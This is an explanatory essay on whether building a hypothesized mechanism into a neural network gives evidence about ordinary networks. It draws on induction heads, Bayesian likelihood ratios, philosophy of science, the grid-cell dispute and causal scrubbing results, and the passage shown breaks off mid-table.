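# Testing interpretability hypotheses by building them into models: when the evidence is circular

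## What it means to build a hypothesis into a model

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that studies the numbers inside a neural network to try to explain how the network computes its outputs. Engineers choose how a network learns, but nobody writes down how the trained network completes a sentence or adds two numbers, so researchers have to guess and then test the guess. A mechanistic hypothesis is a guess about which parts of a network produce a given behaviour and what steps those parts carry out. Together, the parts and steps make up a mechanism. A circuit is a small set of connected parts said to carry out one behaviour.

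A researcher can test such a guess by looking for the mechanism in an existing network or by making a network that has it. For example, a researcher who suspects that language models copy repeated phrases in a certain way can construct a model that copies in that way, or train one under conditions that favour it, and then study that model. This is a built-in model, meaning a network whose weights, architecture, starting point or training someone chose so that it has the hypothesized mechanism or acquires it more easily. An unconstrained model comes from ordinary training, with nothing added to favour the mechanism. If a researcher puts a mechanism into a network and then finds it there, the finding may provide no evidence about any other network.

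### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At each position it holds a vector (a list of numbers) that passes through a stack of layers. A typical layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately.

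Each layer adds to the vector and leaves the earlier contents in the sum, which is called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared channel through which the components exchange information, because later layers can read what earlier layers write.

An attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at the current position against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. It then transforms this average and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Loosely, the query describes what information to look for, the key describes what information a position has, and the value is the information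 the head moves. A head "attends to" a position when that position has a large weight.

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. They determine what a head would do on any text. Activations are the values the network computes with those weights for one input, so a head's activations show only what it did on that input.

### The induction head

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later. B is then a good guess for the next token, for example when A is a rare first name and B is the surname. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied the attention heads that make this prediction. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. This rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it works even on random tokens, where a memorized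 table of common word pairs wouldn't help.

In the sequence A B C D A, a previous-token head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before it. The position holding B then carries "preceded by A", and the position holding C carries "preceded by B". In a later layer, the induction head's query at the final A matches the key at B, because that position carries "preceded by A". The head attends to B and copies it forward, which raises the probability the model assigns to B as the next token.

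The previous-token head has to act first, because until it does, the position holding B contains only B and its place in the sequence, and nothing about A. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), B and the later A start out with no shared information, so a query from the later A has nothing at B to match. The mechanism needs two attention layers because heads in the same layer all read the residual stream as it stood before that layer, and so can't use each other's output.

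The induction heads task normally takes two layers, but a single layer isn't ruled out. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a lower bound on the size a one-layer transformer needs to solve it. Size here means the number of heads times the width of the vectors times the bits of precision in the arithmetic. For a single layer, that product must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed width are enough, and the precision need only grow with the logarithm of the length.

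Their proof turns the transformer into a messaging scheme. Alice holds k secret bits, and Bob wants one of them, but only Bob knows which. If Alice may send only one message and hears nothing back, that message must be at least k bits long. The input sequence alternates Alice's bits with markers that Bob sets. He puts a question mark directly before the bit he wants, zeros before the others, and a final question mark at the end. Applying the induction rule to that last question mark returns the bit Bob wants. In a one-layer transformer, the last position receives only a weighted average over the sequence, and Alice can summarize her share of that average in a message whose length is proportional to the transformer's size. For Bob to recover his bit, this message must be at least k bits long, so the transformer's size must grow with k.

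### Removing parts and swapping values

An attention head can attend to the right place without the model depending on it, so researchers test for dependence by interfering with the computation and watching the output.

Ablation removes a part's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. On the sequence A B C D A, a researcher replaces the previous-token head's output with its average. If the probability of B drops sharply, the prediction depended on that head. The average is often safer than zero because later layers may never receive a zero in normal operation, so the damage could come from the unusual input rather than from losing the head.

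An interchange intervention tests what an internal value stands for by replacing it with the value computed on another input. For example, the correct prediction is B after A B C D A and D after C B A D A. A researcher can copy the previous-token head's outputs from the run on the second input into the run on the first. If those outputs record which token came before, the prediction should switch from B to D. The hypothesis thus predicts a specific new answer, whereas ablation only shows whether the model gets worse, which can happen for many reasons.

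### Four places to put a hypothesis

The most complete way to build a mechanism into a model is to set its weights by hand, without training. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects recipes for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's parameters, including one for an induction head.

A researcher can also alter the architecture, the fixed plan of a model's parts and how they connect. The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) have an extra head built to copy from earlier in the text. A much milder change can simply make the mechanism easier to form, as in the "smeared key" experiment of Olsson and colleagues.

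Initialization is the set of weights a model starts training from, usually random. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), researchers grafted the induction circuit of a trained donor model into an otherwise random model. After the new model was trained on 30 million words, this circuit alone gave about 80% of the benefit of starting from the whole donor.

The remaining way to build in a hypothesis is through training, by changing the objective or the data. A researcher might add a penalty to the objective that shrinks as one chosen head puts more of its attention on the preceding token. The data can also matter. The donor in *What Survives the Reset* got its circuit from "pre-pretraining", a short preliminary round of training on text, and the choice of that text affects which tendencies a model has when the main round begins.

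Building a mechanism into a model guarantees that the model uses it only if someone sets the weights by hand. With other methods, training can leave an added head idle or overwrite a grafted circuit. It can also satisfy a penalty with a head that attends to the preceding token but whose output no later layer uses.

### Why build one in at all

When a method explains some behaviour of an unconstrained model, there is no record of the true mechanism to check the explanation against. Matching the model's outputs is not enough, because two quite different procedures can give the same answers on every input a researcher tries. The stronger requirement is faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, not just its outputs. Barez and colleagues point to a related problem, incompleteness. An analysis can identify a genuine causal pathway but miss others that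 contribute to the same behaviour, which makes it hard to know whether the pathway is sufficient or just one of several.

The problem is particularly clear in work by Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through training and performed more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. For small models made only of attention layers, they rated their evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning as strong and causal. (In-context learning is a model's improvement at prediction from information in its input, with no change to its weights.) They rated the evidence as medium and correlational for large models, which are the ones people most want to understand.

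Researchers who build a mechanism into a model know in advance all or most of the correct answer, which they lack for an ordinary model. They can check whether an interpretability method recovers what they built in, and they can compare two networks that differ in one chosen respect. Misjudging what these tests establish now has practical consequences. The AI company Anthropic has turned its interpretability team towards near-term safety work, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a growing urgency to deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Such monitors could miss what they are meant to catch if they are based on a wrong account of the mechanism.

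### Existence, learnability and use

The statement "Transformers use induction heads" combines three claims that need different evidence. The existence claim is that some network of a given kind can carry out the mechanism. The learnability claim is that ordinary training tends to find it. The use claim is that unconstrained models do carry it out and rely on it for the behaviour in question. Being clear about which claim a result is supposed to support removes a good deal of confusion.

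A single example is enough to prove an existence claim. The induction head that Yang and colleagues set by hand proves that a network can implement one, but it doesn't show whether training would learn it. They also construct a network for a variant of the task in which the model must predict whichever token has most often followed the current one. This network keeps a separate running count for every ordered pair of tokens, which means 16 counts for the four-letter alphabet in their example and 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The construction proves that such a network exists, but it would be very surprising if ordinary training on text ever arrived at it.

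Training can also fail to produce less extravagant mechanisms. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a transformer with three attention layers of one head each. This architecture can implement more than one induction circuit, and the experiment follows three competing ones. After training, the researchers built three reduced networks, each keeping only the weights of one circuit, and named as winner the circuit whose network made the best predictions. The winner depends on the initialization, so proving that one of these circuits can do the task doesn't show that training will produce it.

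There is good evidence that transformers can learn the basic induction head through training. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads appear early in training in language models of every size they examined, except those with only one layer. Sanford and colleagues report that Alberto Bietti and colleagues gave an explicit two-layer construction and also successfully trained two-layer transformers on the task, while one-layer transformers were hard to train.

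Experiments on artificial tasks deserve a little more suspicion. In the three-layer experiment, the researchers restricted the data so that an induction circuit was the only solution, so any successful training run had to produce one. This is a sensible way to study which induction circuit forms, but the choice of data already determines that some induction circuit will form if training succeeds. A model trained on ordinary text has many other ways to lower its error.

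A mechanism can also form reliably in ordinary training without being what produces a given behaviour. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested this for few-shot learning, in which the prompt shows ten worked examples of a task and then a new case to solve. They studied 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and compared two candidate explanations: induction heads and "function-vector" heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. Ablating the induction heads reduced accuracy. But some heads score highly on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablation while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing heads at random. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads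 still did serious damage. Because the control protects any head that does both jobs, the result concerns only heads that do induction and little else. Even so, it counts strongly against the view that induction heads drive few-shot learning in large models.

Yin and Steinhardt's finding that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads does not show that induction heads are useless. Olsson and colleagues had measured in-context learning differently, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When Yin and Steinhardt ran their ablations against that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the margin narrowed as models grew. A claim that a model uses a component is therefore always about a particular behaviour, and researchers had used "in-context learning" to refer to two different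 behaviours.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads began training as induction heads and changed later, while the reverse never happened. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex mechanism that replaces it. If they are right, a large model may need induction heads to become good at few-shot learning but hardly need them afterwards, and ablating them in the trained model would not reveal the earlier need.

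## When a result counts as evidence and when it was guaranteed

If a researcher sets an induction head by hand in a model and then finds it on inspection, the reasoning is circular only if they conclude from this that unconstrained models use induction heads too. The inspection would have found the head whether or not unconstrained models use them, so it isn't evidence either way.

Comparing two probabilities makes this exact. Let H be the use claim and E the result of a test. The likelihood ratio is

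P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

where P(E | H) is the probability of getting the result if the use claim is true, and P(E | not H) is the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 means that E supports H, a ratio below 1 means that E counts against H, and a ratio of exactly 1 means that E has no bearing on H. Bayes' theorem turns the ratio into a change of belief. Multiply the odds on H before the test by the ratio, and the product is the odds afterwards. (A probability of 0.3 corresponds to odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43.)

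### Three results from the same starting point

For example, a researcher might give a use claim a probability of 0.3 before testing it. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The researcher builds the mechanism into a model and finds it there. This was certain to happen whether or not unconstrained models use the mechanism, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that they use it stays at 0.3.

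Next, the researcher changes the architecture so that the mechanism forms more easily, and the model gains an ability it used to lack. The "smeared key" experiment of Olsson and colleagues is roughly of this kind. If unconstrained models get the ability from this mechanism, the result is very likely, say 0.9. But the altered model might use the mechanism only because the change made it easier to form, while ordinary models get the same ability another way. If the probability of the result in that case is 0.4, the likelihood ratio is 2.25 and the probability of the use claim rises to about 0.49.

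Finally, suppose that the built-in model makes an odd mistake and the researcher checks whether an unconstrained model makes it too. For example, a model might be built to add numbers by checking only the column immediately to the right of each digit for a carry. For 445 + 556, the tens digits add to 9, so the model misses the carry into the hundreds column and answers 901 instead of 1001. If an ordinary model trained on addition also answers 901, the mistake is hard to explain unless it adds in the same way. If the probability of this shared mistake is 0.8 when the ordinary model uses the same method and 0.1 when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 8 and the probability of the use claim rises to about 0.77.

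| Result E | P(E given H) | P(E given not H) | Ratio | H after E occurs | H after E fails to occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The built-in model contains the mechanism | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | cannot happen |
| An ability appears once the mechanism is easy to form | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| The unconstrained model makes the predicted mistake | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.77 | 0.09 |

The last column suggests that making a mechanism easier to form is a better way to refute a use claim than to confirm one. Success raises the researcher's credence in the claim from 0.3 to 0.49, while failure would have lowered it to 0.07.

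Most disagreements about built-in tests are about P(E | not H). If almost any helpful change to the architecture would have produced the new ability, the 0.4 should be more like 0.8, and the posterior probability is then only 0.33. P(E | not H) is hard to estimate because "not H" covers many situations. Unconstrained models might use some other mechanism, or several at once. They might also contain the hypothesized mechanism without relying on it for the behaviour, as Yin and Steinhardt found for induction heads and few-shot learning in large models.

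Training can undo a mechanism that a researcher grafted in or encouraged, so finding the mechanism afterwards may be modest evidence that training tends to keep it. It is still poor evidence for the use claim, because a supplied mechanism could survive in a network that would never have developed it without help.

### Data used twice

Philosophers of science have long argued about a related problem, in which a scientist fits a theory to known facts and then cites those facts as support for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes an early version of the distinction, in which a consequence of a theory was a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation if somebody had. Predictivism is the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory was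 fitted to it.

John Worrall thinks that whether a fact supports a theory depends on whether the scientist used it to construct the theory, not on whether the fact was already known. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, and Worrall thinks the explanation supported the theory at least as strongly as any new prediction did. Creationists can write the known fossils into their account of creation, but the fossils then give that account no support because they were used to construct it. Under this requirement, called use-novelty, data used to construct a hypothesis can't also count as support for it.

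In a built-in test, the researcher uses the hypothesis to shape the data, which is the reverse of what happens in Worrall's examples. Read literally, use-novelty doesn't even rule out the guaranteed result, because the researcher may have thought of the induction head before the model containing it was built. The reason for the rule still applies, since in both situations somebody arranged the agreement in advance.

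The literal rule does catch a different mistake. Suppose a researcher notices that ordinary models improve suddenly early in training, builds a model with the suspected mechanism, and adjusts its settings until it improves suddenly at about the same point. The match is weak evidence for the mechanism, because the researcher adjusted the settings to produce it. The mechanism could still gain support if the model also reproduced a feature of ordinary models that played no part in the adjustment.

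### Severe tests

The philosopher Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, shares Worrall's worry but thinks use-novelty is the wrong remedy. She counts data as good evidence for a hypothesis only if they fit the hypothesis and such a good fit would be very improbable if the hypothesis were false. She calls a test that meets both conditions severe.

Mayo's counterexample to use-novelty involves a dent in her 1976 Camaro. She searched near the scene of the accident for a car whose tail fin matched the dent, and found one. The police then had its driver reverse into her car again. The fin fitted the dent perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. Strict use-novelty would exclude the dent as evidence against the driver, because she had used it to find him. But very few innocent cars would have matched, so Mayo counts this as a severe test.

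She puts Immanuel Velikovsky at the other extreme. He believed that ancient peoples had lived through cosmic catastrophes. When a culture that kept good records had no record of a catastrophe, he said its people had collective amnesia. He could say this about any culture without such a record, whether or not anyone there had forgotten anything, so the explanation could never fail.

Severity and the likelihood ratio rank the three invented results in the same order. If the use claim is false, the chance of getting the result is 1 for the guaranteed finding, 0.4 for the new ability and 0.1 for the shared mistake. But Mayo would reject the arithmetic that uses a prior probability, because she treats severity as a property of the testing procedure. A sceptic who gave the use claim a prior probability of 0.01 would raise it only to about 0.07 after the ordinary model answered 901. On Mayo's account,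 the claim passed that test equally well whatever anyone believed beforehand.

Severity also depends on how many things the researcher tried. Suppose the built-in adder makes ten different odd mistakes. If the use claim is false, an ordinary model has an independent 0.1 chance of sharing each mistake, so the chance that it shares at least one is about 0.65. A researcher who reports only the one that matched appears to have a likelihood ratio of 8. If we know only that at least one of the ten matched, the true ratio is about 1.5, which raises the probability of the use claim from 0.30 to 0.40.

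### Guaranteed to answer, or guaranteed to be wrong

*How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (Mayo, 2008) answers an objection raised by Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober. In the example, Marsha measures her desk with a tape, reads 150 centimetres and infers that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres long. Whatever the desk's true length, she would have inferred a length that fitted her reading, so a good fit was guaranteed. Under the severity requirement, an ordinary tape measurement therefore seems not to count as good evidence of the desk's length.

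Mayo replies that this confuses two probabilities. Marsha's procedure is certain to produce some hypothesis that fits the reading, but it is very unlikely to produce a false one. If the desk had been 200 centimetres long, she would have inferred a length of about 200, as she should.

The distinction matters in interpretability because many of its methods always return a result. An automated circuit search may return some circuit for any network. That is harmless as long as a network with a different mechanism would have led to a different circuit. With the hand-set model, the guarantee undermines the evidence, because inspection would have found an induction head even if every unconstrained model copied text in some other way.

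*Use-Novelty, Severity, and a Systematic Neglect of Relevant Alternatives* (2022) questions whether severity is the right criterion for evidence. It grants that data used to construct a hypothesis can sometimes test it severely. But it finds a parallel in severity between respectable confidence intervals and "gellerization", Mayo's name for manoeuvres like Velikovsky's, and concludes that use-novelty fits our intuitions about good tests at least as well. Part of the difficulty is deciding which alternatives to consider when asking what would happen if the hypothesis were false. This is especially hard for built-in tests, because the rival mechanism is often specified only as "something else".

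Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, propose that accommodation is defective only when the method fails to guard against overfitting. A theory overfits when it matches the accidents of a particular set of data along with the real pattern, which makes it worse at predicting new data. A built-in model usually comes with many free choices, such as the strength of a penalty, the layer it applies to and the length of training. If a researcher needs a different combination for every behaviour, the matches with ordinary models probably reflect those choices. The matches would be much more impressive if the researcher fixed one combination in advance and then tested it on behaviours that had no part in choosing it.

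### Using part of a theory to test another part

Researchers often can't test one part of a theory without assuming another. If every such assumption made a test circular, much of physics would be circular. In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), Clark Glymour calls this kind of testing "bootstrapping" and explains when it is legitimate. A scientist may use some parts of a theory to calculate, from the data, the quantities that another part mentions. The data support that other part if the calculated values agree with it and if different data could have produced, by the same calculation, values that contradict it.

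The gas law PV = kT, for example, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a fixed sample of gas through a constant k that instruments can't measure directly. A scientist can assume the law and calculate k from one set of measurements. A pressure of 100, a volume of 2 and a temperature of 300 give a k of 2/3. These measurements alone don't test the law, because some value of k would fit any single set. But with k fixed, the law predicts a pressure of 150 when the temperature rises to 450 at the same volume. A reading of 130 would refute the law, even though the scientist assumed it to calculate k.

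The induction head hypothesis says that a previous-token head records which token came before each position, and that a later head uses this record to decide where to attend. A researcher can assume the first part and test the second in an unconstrained model by using an interchange intervention to swap "preceded by A" for "preceded by C". If the second part is right, the later head's attention should move, but it might not. In a model with hand-set weights, the researcher wrote both parts, so a correct inspection could never have given a negative answer.

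At least in intent, all four accounts rule out a guaranteed result as evidence. They differ over cases where the data helped shape the hypothesis. Suppose a researcher ablates each of the 144 heads of an ordinary model in turn, finds one whose removal destroys copying and little else, and infers that this head is essential for copying. Under a strict reading of use-novelty, the ablation that selected the head can't also support the claim about it. For Mayo, this resembles the dented Camaro case, and she would ask how often such a search would turn up so striking a head if none were essential. Hitchcock and Sober would ask whether the effect holds on other texts. Glymour's condition is met because the ablations could have shown that no single head mattered. Mayo's question seems the most useful because the researcher can answer it, for instance by measuring how much the damage varies across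 heads and texts.

### The grid cell dispute

Neuroscientists have had this argument about real experiments on more than 11,000 artificial networks. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a part of the mammalian brain involved in navigation. As an animal moves around a room, each grid cell fires at points that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Several groups had reported that artificial networks develop units that fire like grid cells when trained on path integration, the task of tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. If the task alone produces such units, that would be a reason to think the brain has grid cells because it path integrates.

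Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested whether it does. In their setup, as in most of the earlier work, a simulated animal wanders around a square arena 2.2 metres wide. The network receives the starting position and then a stream of velocities, and it learns to output the current position. The researcher chooses the form of that output, called the readout, and this choice greatly affected the results. The readout can be x and y coordinates, a distance and an angle, or the activity of a bank of artificial "place cells", each of which should be active near one spot. That activity can follow a plain Gaussian bump, or a bump surrounded by a ring of inhibition, which researchers make by subtracting a wider bump from a narrower one.

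Schaeffer and colleagues varied the architecture, the optimizer, the readout and many other settings. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those had activity that could pass for grid cells. Both the scoring and the search were generous, since a single unit with a high grid score qualified a network, and the researchers had concentrated on settings close to those that had worked for earlier groups.

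The readout largely determined which networks developed grid cells. Networks with readouts of coordinates, angles or plain Gaussian bumps didn't develop them. Networks whose readouts were bumps with an inhibitory surround did, but mainly with one version, the "difference of softmaxes", which normalizes the bumps before subtracting them. Earlier papers had described a difference of Gaussians with equal amplitudes, but their code used the softmax version. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the readout the papers described, no grid cells appeared. They then trained 1,086 networks with Gaussian differences chosen from the range in which grid cells were theoretically possible. Only one scored better than the softmax networks, and two others that differed from it only in their random seed scored poorly.

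### Why the readout produces a lattice

The explanation comes largely from the people Schaeffer and colleagues were criticizing. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, analyse a simplified problem in which a layer of units has to reproduce the activity of the place cells. Schaeffer and colleagues restate the core of the theory as an equation for how training changes g, the map of where one unit fires:

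dg/dt = Σg − λg

Here Σ measures how similar the target place-cell activity is at each pair of locations, and λ is a constant that limits growth. The map is a sum of waves with different spatial frequencies k. Each wave grows at a rate that depends on how much of its frequency the target contains, so the strongest frequency in the target comes to dominate the unit.

For a Gaussian bump of width σ, the strength at frequency k is proportional to exp(−σ²k²), which is greatest at k = 0, where the map is flat. Subtracting a wider bump removes the low frequencies and can leave a peak at a frequency k* above zero, so training favours waves with a spacing of 2π/k*. If the units also can't have negative activity, the theory predicts that training favours three such waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a hexagonal lattice.

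This derivation doesn't use velocity. The lattice and its spacing follow from the target, which the researcher chose. Consistent with this, Schaeffer and colleagues found that widening the target bumps increased the grid spacing. Almost all of their networks had just one spacing, while the brain has several, each about 1.4 times the next smaller one.

Sorscher and colleagues trained three different architectures, including a simple feedforward network that doesn't path integrate, on the same kinds of target. All three developed hexagonal grids when the target had a surround and activity was non-negative. They present this as a sign of how universal the grids are, but it also means that grid cells appear with the right target whether or not a network path integrates. P(E | not H) is therefore close to 1 for the hypothesis that path integration is responsible.

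### The reply, and what survives it

Sorscher and colleagues make a more qualified claim than some earlier headlines did. They say that grids arise in path-integrating networks under simple, biologically plausible constraints, and that non-negative firing and outputs with a surround are essential. They also object that older models couldn't show that grids are the best solution to anything, because scientists had set the connections by hand to produce a lattice. Training a network is supposed to be a less biased way to search for solutions.

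They replied to the criticism in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues quote and dispute that reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). By their account, the reply treats the criticism as a charge of undisclosed fine-tuning and maintains that the unified theory already accounted for the negative results. It also argues that plain Gaussian targets can produce lattices under the right settings, and includes new code to demonstrate this. It further argues that the softmax readout is robust to changes in bump width.

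Schaeffer and colleagues answered with more experiments. The new code used a more complicated architecture and dropout, which randomly switched off half of the relevant units during training. When they reduced the dropout, the lattices disappeared and the networks path integrated just as well. The claim of robustness rested on widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, but over a range of 8 to 20 centimetres, grids were still very sensitive to width, even in networks as large as those in the reply.

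Schaeffer and colleagues have clearly refuted the broad claim that training a network to path integrate is enough to produce grid cells, because thousands of networks learned the task without developing grid cells. The narrower claim, that grids can arise when the outputs have a surround and activity can't be negative, still holds, though grids arise less reliably than the theory suggests. Its relevance to the brain depends on whether real place cells resemble those outputs.

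That question can't be answered from the 10% figure, which is a share of the settings researchers chose to try. The brain isn't a random sample from those settings, and if biology imposed exactly the conditions that produce grids, their rarity in the sweep would be irrelevant. The better evidence is a smaller experiment in which Schaeffer and colleagues made the place cells more realistic, giving them several firing locations each and a mixture of sizes. The networks still tracked position accurately, but grid cells no longer appeared.

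Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London who wasn't involved in the work, told the McGovern Institute that training a network and then checking whether the brain works the same way is informative, whatever the answer. He said it is less surprising when a network reproduces a result that everyone already knows, because a network has so many parameters. This is close to Worrall's complaint about the fossils, because the known shape of grid cell firing guided the choice of target and then counted as evidence when it reappeared in the network.

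The hand-wired models that Sorscher and colleagues criticize do fairly well by this standard. Their designers built in the lattice, but as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, the models also predicted that the relationships between pairs of grid cells would stay the same across environments and behavioural states, and recordings from animals later confirmed this. (Fiete helped to develop one of the models, so their assessment isn't neutral.) Building the lattice into the models did not guarantee that result in animals. A model can therefore be designed entirely by hand and still lead to strong evidence if it predicts something that researchers can check in the system they care about.

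### Would the method reveal that the mechanism is absent?

A close match with recordings from the real system can still be weak evidence. One group had reported that path-integrating networks explained almost as much of the activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex as recordings from other mice did. They used regression, which finds the weighted combination of network units that best predicts each neuron. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that networks with more varied activity would score well on this measure regardless of mechanism, because regression would have a wider range of signals to combine. The score rose with the dimensionality of the activity across the architectures they tested, though they cautioned that this correlation wasn't yet strong evidence. Their 2023 paper also cites Yena Han, Tomaso Poggio and Brian Cheung, who included the correct network among the candidates and found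 that regression was poor at identifying it.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, ask for this kind of check in interpretability. Following Mayo, they want to know how likely the method is to reveal that the hypothesized mechanism is absent when it is absent. They recommend making predictions that differ at least from those for an untrained model, and comparing the hypothesized mechanism with any other plausible one that predicts the same thing. They also suggest testing methods on systems whose design is already known, to see whether they can reject a false hypothesis.

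Models with a built-in mechanism are well suited to measuring a detection method's error rates, and using them for this isn't circular. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher builds 20 models that copy text with an induction head and 20 that copy in some other way. A detection method reports an induction head in 18 of the first group and 2 of the second, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9 to 0.1, or 9. If the method then reports an induction head in an unconstrained model, a researcher who gave a probability of 0.3 that the model contains one should raise it to about 0.79. Finding out whether the model relies on that head takes a further test. The calculation also assumes that the method has the same error rates on the unconstrained model as on the built ones, and it may not if the unconstrained model copies in a way that nobody thought to build.

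## Testing the hypothesis inside the unmodified model

Error rates measured on models built to contain a mechanism may not carry over to an ordinary model. A researcher can avoid this problem by testing the hypothesis directly on the ordinary model. Nobody has built the mechanism into that model, so the test can show that the hypothesis is wrong. But the researcher still chooses the tools, and some are flexible enough to create the structure they are meant to detect.

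### Causal scrubbing

In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a general test of this kind. A mechanistic hypothesis implies that certain activations are interchangeable. The test swaps them all at once and measures how well the network still performs.

The researcher first writes the hypothesis as two graphs and a mapping. One graph, G, describes the network's computation, with a node for each part. The other graph, I, is the interpretation, and its nodes are simple features such as "the first number is above 3". The mapping pairs each node of I with the part of G that supposedly computes it. The researcher may redraw G to suit the hypothesis, for example by splitting an attention layer into separate heads, as long as the redrawn graph gives the same output on every input.

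If the hypothesis is right, two kinds of activation swap should not harm the model's performance. A part of G with no partner in I is irrelevant under the hypothesis, so it can take its activation from any other input. A part with a partner can take its activation from any input that gives the partner the same value.

Both swaps are forms of resampling ablation, which replaces an activation with the one the network computes on another input. Redwood Research prefers this to the two kinds of ablation described earlier because even an average can be a value the network never produces. Resampling uses an activation the network does produce and removes only its connection to the current input.

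### A small example by hand

The following example adapts one from Redwood Research. Each input is three whole numbers from 0 to 7, all equally likely, and the network must answer "true" if the first or the second is above 3. Under the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D answers "true" if either check succeeds. Part C also feeds into D but supposedly doesn't matter.

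Suppose the reference input is (5, 1, 7), for which the correct answer is "true". The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. The output should depend only on D, and D's value here is "true". The algorithm picks another input at random for which D should also be "true", say (2, 6, 3).
2. On that input A's check fails and B's succeeds. For A the algorithm picks an input whose first number is 3 or less, say (0, 5, 5), and for B one whose second number is above 3, say (7, 4, 1). For C it picks anything.
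3. A should depend only on the first number, so A receives the 0 from its new input and takes the other two numbers from yet another random input. B likewise receives the 4, with random numbers in the other places.
4. The network computes A, B and C from these inputs, then D, then the output. The researcher compares the output with the correct answer for (5, 1, 7).

The network never sees (5, 1, 7), but if the hypothesis is right it will still answer "true". Repeating this for many reference inputs gives an average loss for the scrubbed network, and the usual score compares that loss with two others:

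loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the untouched network, and L_shuffled is its loss when the researcher shuffles the correct answers among the inputs. A score of 100% means the swaps did not increase the average loss, while 0% means the scrubbed network did as badly as if its answers were unrelated to the inputs.

Suppose the network in the example always answers correctly, and let the loss be its error rate. The correct answer is "true" three quarters of the time, so with shuffled answers the error rate is 2 × 3/4 × 1/4, or 0.375. The full hypothesis gives a scrubbed error rate of 0 and recovers 100%. Under a hypothesis that leaves B out, only the first number matters, so the algorithm gives B a random input. The answer is still right when the first number is above 3 and is right half the time otherwise, so the error rate is 0.25.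 This hypothesis recovers (0.375 − 0.25) / 0.375, or about 33%.

A network that ignored its input and always answered "true" would also have an error rate of 0.25. Shuffling a confident network's answers makes it confidently wrong, so the score can look respectable even when the hypothesis preserves no more performance than a constant answer would.

### What scrubbing found about induction heads

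In a companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the Redwood team applied the method to an ordinary language model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. They identified two likely induction heads in the second layer and a previous-token head in the first. They then tested the model on web text, using only positions where the current token was one that induction tends to help with, but they did not check whether induction would help at any particular position.

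The model's loss on these positions was 0.160. When the team replaced the induction heads' outputs with outputs computed on unrelated text, it rose to 0.213. The heads' contribution is the difference, 0.053, and in this experiment the team reported the share of it that each hypothesis restored. (The 0% point is thus the loss without working induction heads, not the loss with shuffled answers.)

The naive hypothesis, which is the textbook account, is that the induction head's query and value depend only on the token at their own position, and its key depends only on what the previous-token head copied from the position before. Testing each of these claims alone restored a fair amount, but testing them together restored only 35%. The team then loosened the hypothesis in stages.

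| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive hypothesis | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, with attention patterns taken from unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The same, with the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The previous-token head and three "same-token" heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
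| Same-token heads treated as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| The same, with special cases for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

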